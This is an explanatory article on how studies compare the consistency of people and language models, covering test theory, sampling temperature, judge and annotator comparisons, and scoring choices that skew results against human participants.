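# Comparing the consistency of people and AI models when the human data are noisy

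## What it means to be more consistent

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Researchers now routinely give these models personality questionnaires, opinion polls, moral dilemmas and marking tasks that psychologists wrote for people, and compare their answers with people's. They often report that the model was more consistent than the human participants. "More consistent" can mean four different things, and a model can be more consistent than people in one sense but less consistent in another. Part of the gap can also come from how researchers collected the human answers.

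### Four kinds of consistency

Repeat consistency means giving the same answer when asked the same question again, as when someone rates a film seven out of ten on Monday and again on Friday. Language models are less consistent in this way than people tend to expect machines to be. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models received three questionnaire items twice in identical wording, and the two answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of the usable pairs.

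Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Someone who opposes "raising the bus fare" should also oppose "charging passengers more to ride the bus". In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models reworded versions of factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only a little between wordings, but individual answers flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%.

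Coherence is whether answers to different questions fit together. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should prefer tea to cocoa. If they instead pick cocoa over tea every time, their answers are repeatable but incoherent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large failures of coherence in language models' stated preferences, so that no single set of dollar values could account for a model's choices. People are incoherent too, and the paper acknowledges that a designer needs to know whether the models do worse than the people they stand in for, but it includes no human data for that comparison.

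Agreement between raters is how often different people, or different models, give the same answer to the same item, as when two teachers both mark an essay B. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) observes that human evaluators each bring their own preferences while a single model makes all the evaluations, so one would expect the model to look more consistent. Comparing ten runs of one model with ten different people therefore compares repeat consistency with agreement between raters. It is fairer to use several models. *Rating the Raters* (2026) measured agreement within a group of nine models and within a group of human raters, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models agreed with each other more than the people did on each of five items about written comments. For whether a comment was insulting, alpha was 0.842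 among the models and 0.724 among the people. The difference is real but hard to interpret. The models may agree because they learned from much the same text, and two people who disagree about an insult may just see it differently.

### A stable part and an error

Psychologists' usual starting point for unsteady answers is classical test theory, which treats every observed answer as a sum:

X = T + E

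X is the answer on the page. T is the stable part, the average a person would arrive at if one could ask the same question over and over and wipe their memory in between. E is random error: the misread word, the slip of the mouse, the bad morning. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no connection with T or with one another. Under those assumptions the variances add up (variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean), and reliability is the share of the total that belongs to the stable part:

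reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose 200 people say on a seven-point scale how much they trust their doctor. Their stable levels of trust have a variance of 1.5, and random error adds 0.5. The total variance is 2.0, so reliability is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. If the researcher asks everyone again next month, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the two sets of answers, even if nobody's trust has changed.

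Now suppose the survey reaches the same people at the end of a long questionnaire, and the error variance doubles to 1.0. Their reliability falls to 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. Respondents simulated by a language model, with the same stable variance and an error variance of only 0.05, have a reliability of about 0.97. The model's lead was 0.22 when the participants were fresh and is 0.37 now that they are tired, even though everyone's views are as settled as before.

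For yes-or-no questions, a person's random error rate e is the chance that a single answer differs from the one they would usually give. Two of their answers to the same question match with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), which is 98% at e = 0.01, 82% at e = 0.10 and 68% at e = 0.20. Random error can only lower a person's repeat consistency, so error that affects the human data but not the model's data shifts the comparison in the model's favour.

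Some careless participants click "agree" all the way down the page rather than answering at random. Their repeat consistency is very high because they give the same answers each time, but their coherence is very low because they agree both that they are outgoing and that they are shy. Carelessness can therefore raise one measure of consistency and lower another in the same dataset.

Reliability also depends on who is in the group, although people quote it as a property of the questionnaire. If the trust question is given to 200 people who feel much the same about their doctors, with a stable variance of 0.5, the same error variance of 0.5 yields a reliability of 0.50. These participants are just as careful as the first 200 but differ less from one another. Anyone comparing a reliability figure for people with one for a model needs to know how much spread there was on each side.

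Reliability is also harder to interpret for models. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of language models, that reliability measures for people mainly evaluate the test, because they assume the person taking it has fairly stable traits. A language model may itself be unstable, so a low reliability coefficient could result from a flawed test, an unstable model, or both.

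### Steady answers can be wrong

A respondent can be consistently wrong, because the T in the formula is only the answer they tend towards, and that answer may be false. To separate settled mistakes from guesses, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested 49 participants later in the session on every question they had got wrong, and asked them to justify their choice. Someone who was guessing will often switch answers, while someone with a firm wrong belief will repeat theirs and so score well on repeat consistency.

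Consistency is easily confused with correctness in legal decisions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a hypothetical car-accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model made no errors, meaning that it never departed from the outcome the experiment's design treats as legally correct. The judges did make errors, but a judge who reliably leans towards the more sympathetic party would make them without being inconsistent in any of the four senses.

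More consistency does not necessarily bring better judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model to argue moral questions using rewards that the model itself supplied, and then swapped the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas. The swap reversed the verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the share of replies that accepted the user's own framing of a situation, another irrelevant influence, rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Inconsistency can also be a good thing. A person who thinks a dilemma over between Monday and Friday and changes their mind for a good reason lowers their repeat consistency.

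### Why a model's answers vary

A language model doesn't get tired, but its answers do vary, mostly by design. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, in a process called sampling. The software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it more evenly.

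Temperature has a large effect on consistency. If the raw score for "yes" is one point higher than the score for "no" on a yes-or-no question, a model at temperature 1 answers "yes" 73% of the time, and two separate runs match 61% of the time. At temperature 0.2, it answers "yes" more than 99% of the time, and two runs match 99% of the time. The model is the same in both cases, so the 38-point gain in repeat consistency comes entirely from the temperature setting.

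Real Python, a programming tutorial site, warns that a model's output can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the top-scoring token and the output should stay the same. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found such variation in cloud-hosted models. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's answers were the same across three runs for 32% to 60% of items, depending on the prompt and the experiment. Those figures may overstate the problem, because a model run on the researchers' own machines, where the output should repeat exactly, gave the same answers for only 49% to 58% of items. Something besides sampling probably affected the count.

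Models also differ from each other under identical settings, so a claim about how consistent "AI" is means little unless it names the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) ran the same prompt ten times for each simulated respondent at a temperature of 0.2. On two survey questions, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly the same answers every time, with alphas of at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini had alphas of 0.60 and 0.77.

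Researchers are also losing control of temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets a non-default temperature, and the same can happen with Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message showing that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default value of 1. Many published consistency figures come from models run at or near temperature 0, so they can't be applied to models that reject that setting. The only way to learn how much those models' answers vary is to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

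Measured consistency also depends on how the researcher repeats the question. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request as "independent and stateless", meaning that nothing carries over from an earlier exchange unless the developer sends the earlier messages along. Asking each question in a fresh conversation is therefore like questioning a person who has forgotten the previous occasion. If the researcher instead repeats the question within one conversation, the model predicts its second answer from text that includes the first, so the two answers are not independent. Human participants can't be made to forget, and one who remembers Monday's answer may repeat it on Friday to seem consistent, which inflates the measure of human consistency.

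### Where the human answers come from

Many participants in these comparisons come from online panels, groups of people who have signed up with a company or platform to answer surveys, usually for money. Others are crowdworkers, who earn a fee for each task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Paying per task rewards speed, and some participants hurry or stop reading. Researchers try to catch them with attention checks, items with a known correct response, such as "choose 'strongly disagree' on this line".

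Checks remove only some of the error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which asked people to choose between pairs of chatbot replies, discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because the answers were incomplete, the participant had failed an attention check or the behaviour looked otherwise abnormal. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same reply only 68% of the time. Some of the changes are error, and some may come from people who had no strong preference to begin with.

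### Findings in both directions

Published studies disagree on whether people or models are more consistent. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had 34 models rate the same 12 personal profiles repeatedly, and the average intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient, was 0.965. For people answering questionnaires on two occasions, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a pooled published figure of about 0.78 as its benchmark. However, the 12 profiles came in tiers that were meant to differ, and wide differences between the items being rated raise the coefficient for any rater, human or model.

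By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, had 60 people complete personality scales twice, two weeks apart, and ran four models through the same scales 100 times each. They concluded that the people were far more stable and that rewording the items affected the models more. The models were from an older generation and two were small, and the larger ones had the smallest variances. Ye and colleagues found that the wider literature was just as divided. Some studies report stable personality scores and steady answers to value-laden questions, while others report that reordering the options or slightly changing the wording is enough to change the result.

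The study by Wang and colleagues has a more basic problem than the age of its models. It measured people's consistency by the correlation between their two sittings, and the models' consistency by the variance of their scores over 100 runs. A correlation has no units and cannot exceed 1, while a variance is in squared points on the questionnaire's scale, so comparing the two cannot show whether the people or the models were more consistent.

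## Matching the unit, the questions and the score

The mistake in the personality study is easy to catch, but most mismatches are harder to see because both results are percentages or scores on one scale. These mismatches can make people look less consistent than a model even when every participant read and answered carefully. This happens when a researcher reruns one model but asks many different people once each, when the people and the model answered different questions, or when the scoring penalises a person's wavering more heavily than a model's.

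### One decision per judge

Posner and Saran gave the car-accident case to GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of its runs, while the 61 federal judges followed it in 52% of their decisions.

The case comes from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. A woman suffered severe injuries while a friend was driving, and a court assessed damages for her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

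Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case. The court sat either in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place of the accident, or in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They took that to be the state where both parties lived. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Finally, either the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic character (a paramedic, say, instead of a drug dealer). That makes eight versions:

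| Court | Accident | Both parties lived in | More sympathetic | Law the design treats as correct | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Kansas | 4 of 12 |
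| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Plaintiff | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Defendant | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Plaintiff | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Defendant | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |

Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each version, 200 runs in all.

The group sizes in the last column add up to 61, the number of judges. Klerman and Spamann call the design "between-subject", meaning that each participant saw only one version of the case. Each judge decided that version once, so we don't know whether any of them would have decided it the same way a week later. The judges' decisions can therefore be used to measure agreement between raters but not repeat consistency, whereas GPT-5's 25 runs per version measure only repeat consistency.

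By the counts in the table, 157 of the 281 possible pairs of judges who read the same version, or 56%, reached the same result. Two GPT-5 runs on the same version matched 100% of the time. The 56% measures agreement between different judges. A judge's consistency with himself or herself could be anywhere from about 50% to 100%, so the two percentages don't show how much more consistent the model is than a judge.

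In the version in the top row, for example, seven judges applied Nebraska law and six applied Kansas law. The seven could be judges who would choose Nebraska every time they were asked, and the six judges who would choose Kansas every time, so that each judge's repeat consistency is 100%, the same as GPT-5's. Or all thirteen could be nearly undecided, each with a 54% chance of choosing Nebraska whenever they were asked, so that their repeat consistency is about 50%. Asking each judge once can't distinguish these possibilities.

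The direction of the error is predictable, though. Let p be the chance that a given judge picks Kansas on a given occasion. Some judges may have a p near 0 and others a p near 1. For any question with two answers,

average repeat consistency = agreement between different judges + 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across the judges. A variance can't be negative, so people on average match themselves at least as often as they match one another. The more settled their differences are, the bigger the gap between the two figures. Anyone who sets a model's reruns against agreement among people therefore understates how steady the people are, unless all of them lean exactly the same way.

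### Level, pattern and occasion

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) divides unwanted variation in professional judgement into three parts, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates with examples. Level noise is a difference in people's averages, as when one judge sentences bank robbers more harshly than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters quote different prices for one specific policy. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

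If the three parts are independent, their variances add:

total noise = level noise + pattern noise + occasion noise

Suppose a group of judges sentences the same offender, and their sentences have a variance of 10 (in squared years), with 4 from level, 5 from pattern and 1 from occasion. A model run many times on the same case gives sentences with a variance of 1, so its standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is one year. The model is as steady as any one of these judges, who would also vary by about one year when deciding the case afresh. It looks more than three times as steady when compared with the whole group, because the group's standard deviation of about 3.2 years also includes the differences between judges.

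The human data in the accident experiment mix all three kinds of noise. Each judge would have to decide several cases to separate level noise from pattern noise, and decide the same case twice to isolate occasion noise. GPT-5's reruns capture only the counterpart of occasion noise, because level noise and pattern noise are differences between decision-makers and the reruns all come from one model.

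How much this matters depends on the size of each part. According to a review on Econlib, Kahneman and colleagues think pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many systems. If that is true of judges, they disagree mostly because each judge reacts to particular facts in a stable way, and they would mostly repeat their own decisions if asked again.

One such reaction may appear in the accident data. Only 31% of the judges applied the Kansas cap, although 46% should have under the law as the study defined it. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges were unwilling to deny a badly injured plaintiff full compensation, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

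A model's rate of following the law is a poor guide to its consistency. GPT-4.1, one of seven other models that Posner and Saran tested, in every run applied the law of the state where the parties lived, whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in. That was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, so it scored 50%, slightly below the judges, even though it always gave the same answer to a given version.

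### What someone in court faces

The best defence of the comparison is that people with a case in court can't choose their judge. It matters much more to them whether another judge in the courthouse would have decided the same way than whether their own judge would have on another day. Kahneman and colleagues' examples of noise include two judges in one courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman recommends a "noise audit" to any organisation whose staff do interchangeable work, and he counts federal judges among such staff.

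This seems right. For a litigant, the correct human figure is the total spread among judges. If one model decided every case, the correct figure for the model would be its variation across reruns. Two people with identical cases would have got the same result 56% of the time from two of these judges and 100% of the time from GPT-5.

But the argument holds only if a single model decides every case. Courts and arbitration firms could well buy different models, or the same model in different years, and then disagreement between models matters too. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, reached the same outcome on every version. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 matched only 50% of the time, because they agreed on every South Dakota version and disagreed on every Wyoming one. The two models that always agreed were the newest in the test, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Uniformity also does harm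 when the single decision-maker is wrong. If GPT-4.1 had been the only judge in Wyoming, every litigant whose accident happened outside the parties' home state would have lost the benefit of the state's rule.

Posner and Saran doubt that the judges' departures from the law were all mistakes. Under the South Dakota standard, a judge weighs where the injury and the conduct happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Shared residence is usually decisive, but it doesn't have to be. One judge applied Kansas law to two Nebraska residents because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. Posner and Saran aren't sure that this was wrong, and they note that the gap between judges and models "may be smaller than it first appears".

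Of the judges' 29 departures from the designated outcome, 26 came under South Dakota's looser standard. Under the Wyoming rule, which leaves much less room for argument, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, and two of the other three cited a public-policy exception to avoid the cap. So if discretion explains the South Dakota results, three decisions remain as evidence against the judges.

Discretion can't explain all of the departures, however. In 14 of the 26 in South Dakota, the judge wrote that the parties lived in different states. They did by the time of the trial, because the defendant had moved. But the doctrine depends on where they lived when the accident happened, so these judges misread it. Even so, the data can't show whether a judge who made this mistake would make it again the next day.

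In the paper, Posner and Saran agree with critics that rerunning a model is more like questioning one person repeatedly than like sampling many people, and they say they aimed to measure the model's average response. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, was less careful. It reported that judges produced "inconsistent outcomes" while AI models applied the rules "with complete consistency", and readers would naturally take both phrases to refer to the same kind of consistency. An earlier study with the same structure, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), compared the older GPT-4o with 31 federal judges who had each decided a war-crimes appeal individually.

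### One model rerun, many human coders

Social scientists often pay people, called coders, to sort texts into categories, such as whether a politician's statement is for or against immigration. They then report how far the coders agree. When chatbots became good enough to do this work, researchers began to report the equivalent figure for models. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), an early and much-cited comparison, compared the agreement between reruns of ChatGPT with the agreement between different human coders. The judges study had the same mismatch, but it is easier to overlook here because both figures are called "intercoder agreement".

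*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) shows the size of the effect by calculating both figures for models on the same texts. Four models labelled 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral, and each did the whole task ten times at temperature 0. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.78 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least consistent of the four, and nearly 1 for the two Llama models.

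Vallejo Vera and Driggers then compared different models, using each model's majority label across its ten runs to remove most of the variation between runs. Alpha was 0.55 between the two OpenAI models and 0.61 across all four models. By the usual rule of thumb, a value above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67 is poor. So the same models on the same texts count as excellent or poor coders depending on whether they are compared with their own reruns or with other models. The disagreement that remains after the majority vote is the machine equivalent of level and pattern noise.

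Rerun agreement also doesn't detect a bias that a model applies every time, so a strongly biased model can still give almost the same labels on every run. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added a party's name to each statement, as an earlier experiment had done with human coders. The Green Party's name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and by about 46 points for the models.

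When researchers compare different models with different people, the models don't always come out ahead. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models agreed with each other more than people did about written comments. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, found the opposite with anthropologists' descriptions of rituals. Pairs of expert coders read each description and marked whether it included six kinds of synchronised behaviour, such as singing or marching in unison, and seven models did the same. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

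kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal here because most rituals lack most of these behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 10% of rituals and two coders mark it at random at that rate, they will match 82% of the time. The human coders matched on 89% of their raw labels, but their average kappa was 0.57. The models' average kappa with each other was 0.23.

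That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 0.23 comes from a pool that mixes large and very small models. One of the seven, a small version of Llama 3.2, marked a behaviour as present in more than 98% of the cases where it was absent, and any pair that includes such a model will agree poorly. A pool of the strongest models might do much better, and a fair human equivalent of the actual pool might include a few people who had not understood the instructions.

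Goodall and colleagues also tested whether a model's labels are more likely to be correct when its reruns agree. They ran four models ten times on a larger set of ritual features. Labels were correct 81% of the time when at least nine in ten runs agreed, and 68% of the time when half or fewer agreed. Across all the labels, the correlation between rerun agreement and correctness was only 0.12, although it reached 0.36 for the best model.

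The table below shows what each study measured. The three rows use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study and measure | Same person again | Different people | Same model again | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner and Saran, share of pairs that match | – | 56% | 100% | 100% (GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), 50% (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1) |
| Vallejo Vera and Driggers, alpha | – | – | 0.78 to nearly 1 | 0.55 to 0.61 |
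| Goodall and colleagues, kappa | – | 0.57 | – | 0.23 |

The first column is empty because none of the human data came from asking anyone twice.

### Different questions under one label

People and models sometimes answer different questions even when a dataset gives their answers the same name. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used essays that crowdworkers had written after reading news stories about harm to people or nature. The writers had also rated their own feelings, such as sympathy and tenderness, from 1 to 7. Llama 3 and GPT-4o then scored the essays for the same feelings.

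Some writers' ratings of their own empathy differed sharply from the models' ratings. One writer said that the article broke their heart but rated their own empathy 1.0, while Llama gave the essay 6.4 and GPT gave it 6.08. Another wrote a flat summary of a mining disaster and rated their own empathy 7.0, while the models gave the essay 1.83 and 1.67. Hasan and colleagues took the close agreement between the models as further evidence that the human scores were wrong.

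Someone who writes about heartbreak and then gives a score of 1 may have read the scale backwards or clicked without looking. But the writers were reporting their own feelings, while the models were estimating those feelings from a short text. Two readers of the same essay will tend to agree because they have the same words in front of them. Their agreement is weak evidence of how a writer felt if that writer felt a lot but wrote drily. The matching human figure would come from other people reading the essays, or from the writers scoring themselves a second time.

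Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. They trained a smaller model to predict empathy scores and tested it on 83 essays whose human scores they had not changed. When they trained it on the original human scores, its predictions correlated 0.536 with the writers' own scores. The correlation rose to 0.589 when they replaced only the human scores that differed from Llama's by more than 4 points, which suggests that many of the extreme scores were errors. It fell to 0.483 when they replaced every score that differed at all. Over the full range, then, Llama's scores were a worse guide to what writers would report than the writers' own noisy scores.

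A question can also fail to measure consistency in both people and models. In Moore, Deshpande and Yang's study of value-laden questions, one group of questions asked whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether people could misuse it if it became legal. The study counts a yes to the first as support for euthanasia and a yes to the second as opposition. Many thoughtful people would say yes to both, which raises their inconsistency score even though these views are coherent.

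### Scoring probabilities against yes or no

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used the right unit, comparing each person's answers with that person's other answers before averaging across people, but its scoring still skewed the comparison. The models it tested, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of interest today for its method.

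Moore and colleagues assembled more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. They asked people only the English questions on controversial American topics. One group of 84 participants answered several related questions about a topic, which tests a form of coherence, and another group of 81 answered reworded versions of the same question, which tests paraphrase consistency. Participants answered yes or no. The researchers sent each prompt to the models once at temperature 0 and recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. A model's answer to a question about nuclear power might therefore be "80% support, 20% oppose", while a person's answer could only be 100% for one side.

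The score is a variant of Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With P and Q as the two answers and M as the average of them,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P × log₂(P / M)

The result is 0 when the two answers are identical and 1 bit when they are completely opposed.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% on one wording and 45% on another. The average M is 50% each way, and KL(P‖M) is 0.55 × log₂(1.1) + 0.45 × log₂(0.9), or about 0.007. The term for the other wording is the same, so the divergence, which averages the two, is about 0.007 bits. If a person who is just as close to undecided says yes to one wording and no to the other, the divergence is 1 bit. That is nearly 140 times as large, even though the person and the model both shifted only from slightly for to slightly against.

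Moore and colleagues' scale gives a less extreme result than this. Their score averages each answer's distance from a central point, and the maximum they give for two options, 0.46, matches the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms. On that scale the wavering model would score about 0.035 and the wavering person 0.46, so the person still looks 13 times less consistent than the model.

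The asymmetry can even make a model with no settled view look perfectly consistent. If a model and a person each have a 70% chance of answering "yes" to every wording of a question, the model scores 0, which is perfect consistency, because its probabilities never change. The person has to give a single answer each time, and two of those answers will differ 42% of the time. Two answers sampled from the model would differ just as often.

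Moore and colleagues used probabilities to distinguish a model that is evenly split between two answers every time from one that is certain of opposite answers on different occasions. A list of yes-or-no answers can't show this difference. Probabilities are a sensible choice for comparing models with one another, but people don't supply theirs, so the people and the models are measured differently.

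On this scale, where a higher score means less consistency, the mean inconsistency across related questions was:

| Respondent | Mean topic inconsistency (maximum 0.46) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, the chat version | 0.19 |
| Llama 3, the base version | 0.12 |

A base model has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. Its low score could mean that it holds steadier positions, or only that its probabilities stay close to the middle whatever the question.

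The quality of the human answers adds to the problem. Moore and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, admitting only workers with at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate, and paid each of them one dollar. Of 195 people, 165 passed the attention checks, which asked them to pick out a particular word from each question. Half of the participants finished within 2.5 minutes. That may be enough time for a short survey, and workers who passed the checks had at least looked at the questions, but any hurried answers that got through count as inconsistency for people and have no equivalent for the models.

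### How the caveat dropped out

Moore and colleagues acknowledged the scoring problem in an appendix. Because participants could give only yes-or-no answers, they wrote, "we likely over-estimate inconsistency for human subjects". They also scored consistency with Shannon entropy, which depends only on which answer was most probable, not on how probable it was. Entropy counts the 55-to-45 model as having changed its answer, just as it does the person. The gap between people and models shrank under this score, which is the closer of the two to a like-for-like comparison.

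The paper's introduction doesn't include this warning. It describes the large models as "as or more consistent than our human participants". The discussion section more modestly puts models "on par with human participants". In the university's news story, Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, says of the models that "sometimes they were even more consistent than human participants". Readers of the news story can't tell that part of the human deficit came from the answer format.

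The same story quotes Jared Moore calling the models "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics". The human participants answered questions only on controversial topics, so the comparison with people covers exactly the questions on which the models did worst. That counts in the models' favour. The score used in the comparison also counts in their favour, but for a much worse reason.

Participants in the paraphrase group had an advantage over the models because each of them saw all the wordings of a question in a single sitting. The wordings were often close, for instance "Do you support the legality of abortion?" and "Do you think abortion should be legally allowed?", so most people would notice the repetition and give the same answer again. The models received each wording as a separate prompt, with no record of their earlier answers. Memory therefore raises people's scores for paraphrase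 consistency, while the scoring favors the models, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. With the related questions, people have no earlier answer to copy, so memory helps them less and the scoring bias is probably the larger effect.

### What to match

The unit of comparison should follow from the claim. To claim that a model repeats itself more reliably than a person does, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions at least twice. To claim that replacing a panel with one model would make outcomes more uniform, they can ask different people once each and rerun the model, as long as they make clear that the human figure measures disagreement among people. To claim that AI raters agree with each other more than human raters do, they need several named models, preferably from different developers. The judges study lacks a second decision on the same case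 from some of the judges, ideally with names and incidental details changed so that they don't recognise the case.

Wording includes the instructions, the background material and the thing the respondent is describing, as well as the text of the question. Posner and Saran handled this well by giving GPT-5 the same facts, briefs and cited cases that the judges had. The empathy study used the same scale for the writers and the models, which made it easy to miss that they had different evidence to go on.

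The simplest way to match answer formats is to make the model commit to one answer, as people must. Sampling that answer from the model's own probabilities is better than taking the most likely option, because it is closer to what people do when they answer once. Alternatively, people can be asked for a number from 0 to 100, but a person's "60" is a considered report, whereas a model's 60% is the probability it gives its next word, so the two may not mean the same thing.

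Once the answers have the same form, the same formula has to be applied to each respondent, human or model, before any averaging. A second formula is also worth trying. One dissenting answer in nine brings entropy to half its maximum but barely changes Moore and colleagues' score. Careless slips in human data are often single stray answers, so the choice of formula can change how much less consistent people look than models.

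Researchers also have to decide whether to let people and the model remember their earlier answers. They can space the questions out so that people have time to forget, and send the model each question in a fresh conversation. Or they can give people all the questions in one sitting and the model all the questions in one conversation. The second option is far cheaper, but it measures how well respondents keep their answers consistent with the ones they remember. Only a repeat survey can measure how often people give the same answer after they have had time to forget it.

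## Measuring how often people repeat their own answers

Researchers measure how often people repeat their own answers with a test-retest study, in which they ask the same people the same questions twice, some time apart. Few comparisons of people with AI models include one, probably in large part because of the cost. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) paid people about 12 cents for each answer in a second round of questions. Each answer from their simulations, in which a language model imitates one particular person, cost about 0.3 cents.

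### Same people, same questions, a chosen gap

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) followed the usual steps in *Twin-2K-500*. They recruited American adults on Prolific and gave them 500 questions in three weekly surveys. Two weeks after the third survey opened, they invited everyone who had finished all three to a fourth. It repeated 88 of the questions, covering 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Each participant saw the same version of every experiment as before, because a different version could itself have changed the answer. The researchers scored each pair of old and new answers from the same person, then averaged the scores across people.

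Some participants drop out between rounds. In this study, 2,509 people finished the first survey and 2,058 finished the fourth. Park and colleagues kept 1,052 of the 1,458 people whom their recruiter counted as finishing the first round. People who come back are probably more diligent than those who don't, so a retest may make the public look a little more consistent than it is.

The length of the gap between the two sessions affects how consistent people appear. After ten minutes people still remember their answers, and after two years some of them will have changed their minds, which will count as inconsistency. Park and colleagues waited two weeks, as did Wang and colleagues in the personality study that found people more consistent than models.

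Park and colleagues checked their two-week retest against the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes that supplied most of their questions. The sociologists Hout and Hastings had estimated the reliability of its core questions from people who answered three times, two years apart. On the 131 questions the two studies share, the two-week correlation averaged 0.81 and the estimated reliability 0.73. Real changes in people's views can only make a retest correlation lower than the reliability, so something else must have made it higher. Park and colleagues suggest that people remembered some of their first answers, or that filling in a form online made a difference. They conclude that a two-week retest, if anything, overstates people's consistency.

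### What a third wave adds

Asking people the same question twice gives one correlation, which reflects both measurement error and real change in their views. Suppose people's answers about how much they trust their doctors correlate at 0.72 across two years. The question could have a reliability of 0.72 if nobody's trust changed, or 0.80 if some people's did. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a way to separate error from change by asking a third time. Hout and Hastings used a version of his method.

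Let R be the reliability of the question, and let s₁₂ be the stability of people's true views between waves 1 and 2, meaning the correlation between what they really thought on the two occasions. Then

r₁₂ = R × s₁₂

r₂₃ = R × s₂₃

r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Error takes the same toll on all three correlations, because each compares just two noisy measurements. Change builds up over time, so it takes a double toll on the correlation between waves 1 and 3. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes the stabilities:

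R = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

If neighbouring waves of a three-wave survey correlate at 0.72 and the first and third correlate at 0.65, the reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.65, or about 0.80, and the stability over each interval is 0.65 / 0.72, or about 0.90. If all three correlations are 0.72, the reliability is 0.72 and people's views didn't shift relative to other people's.

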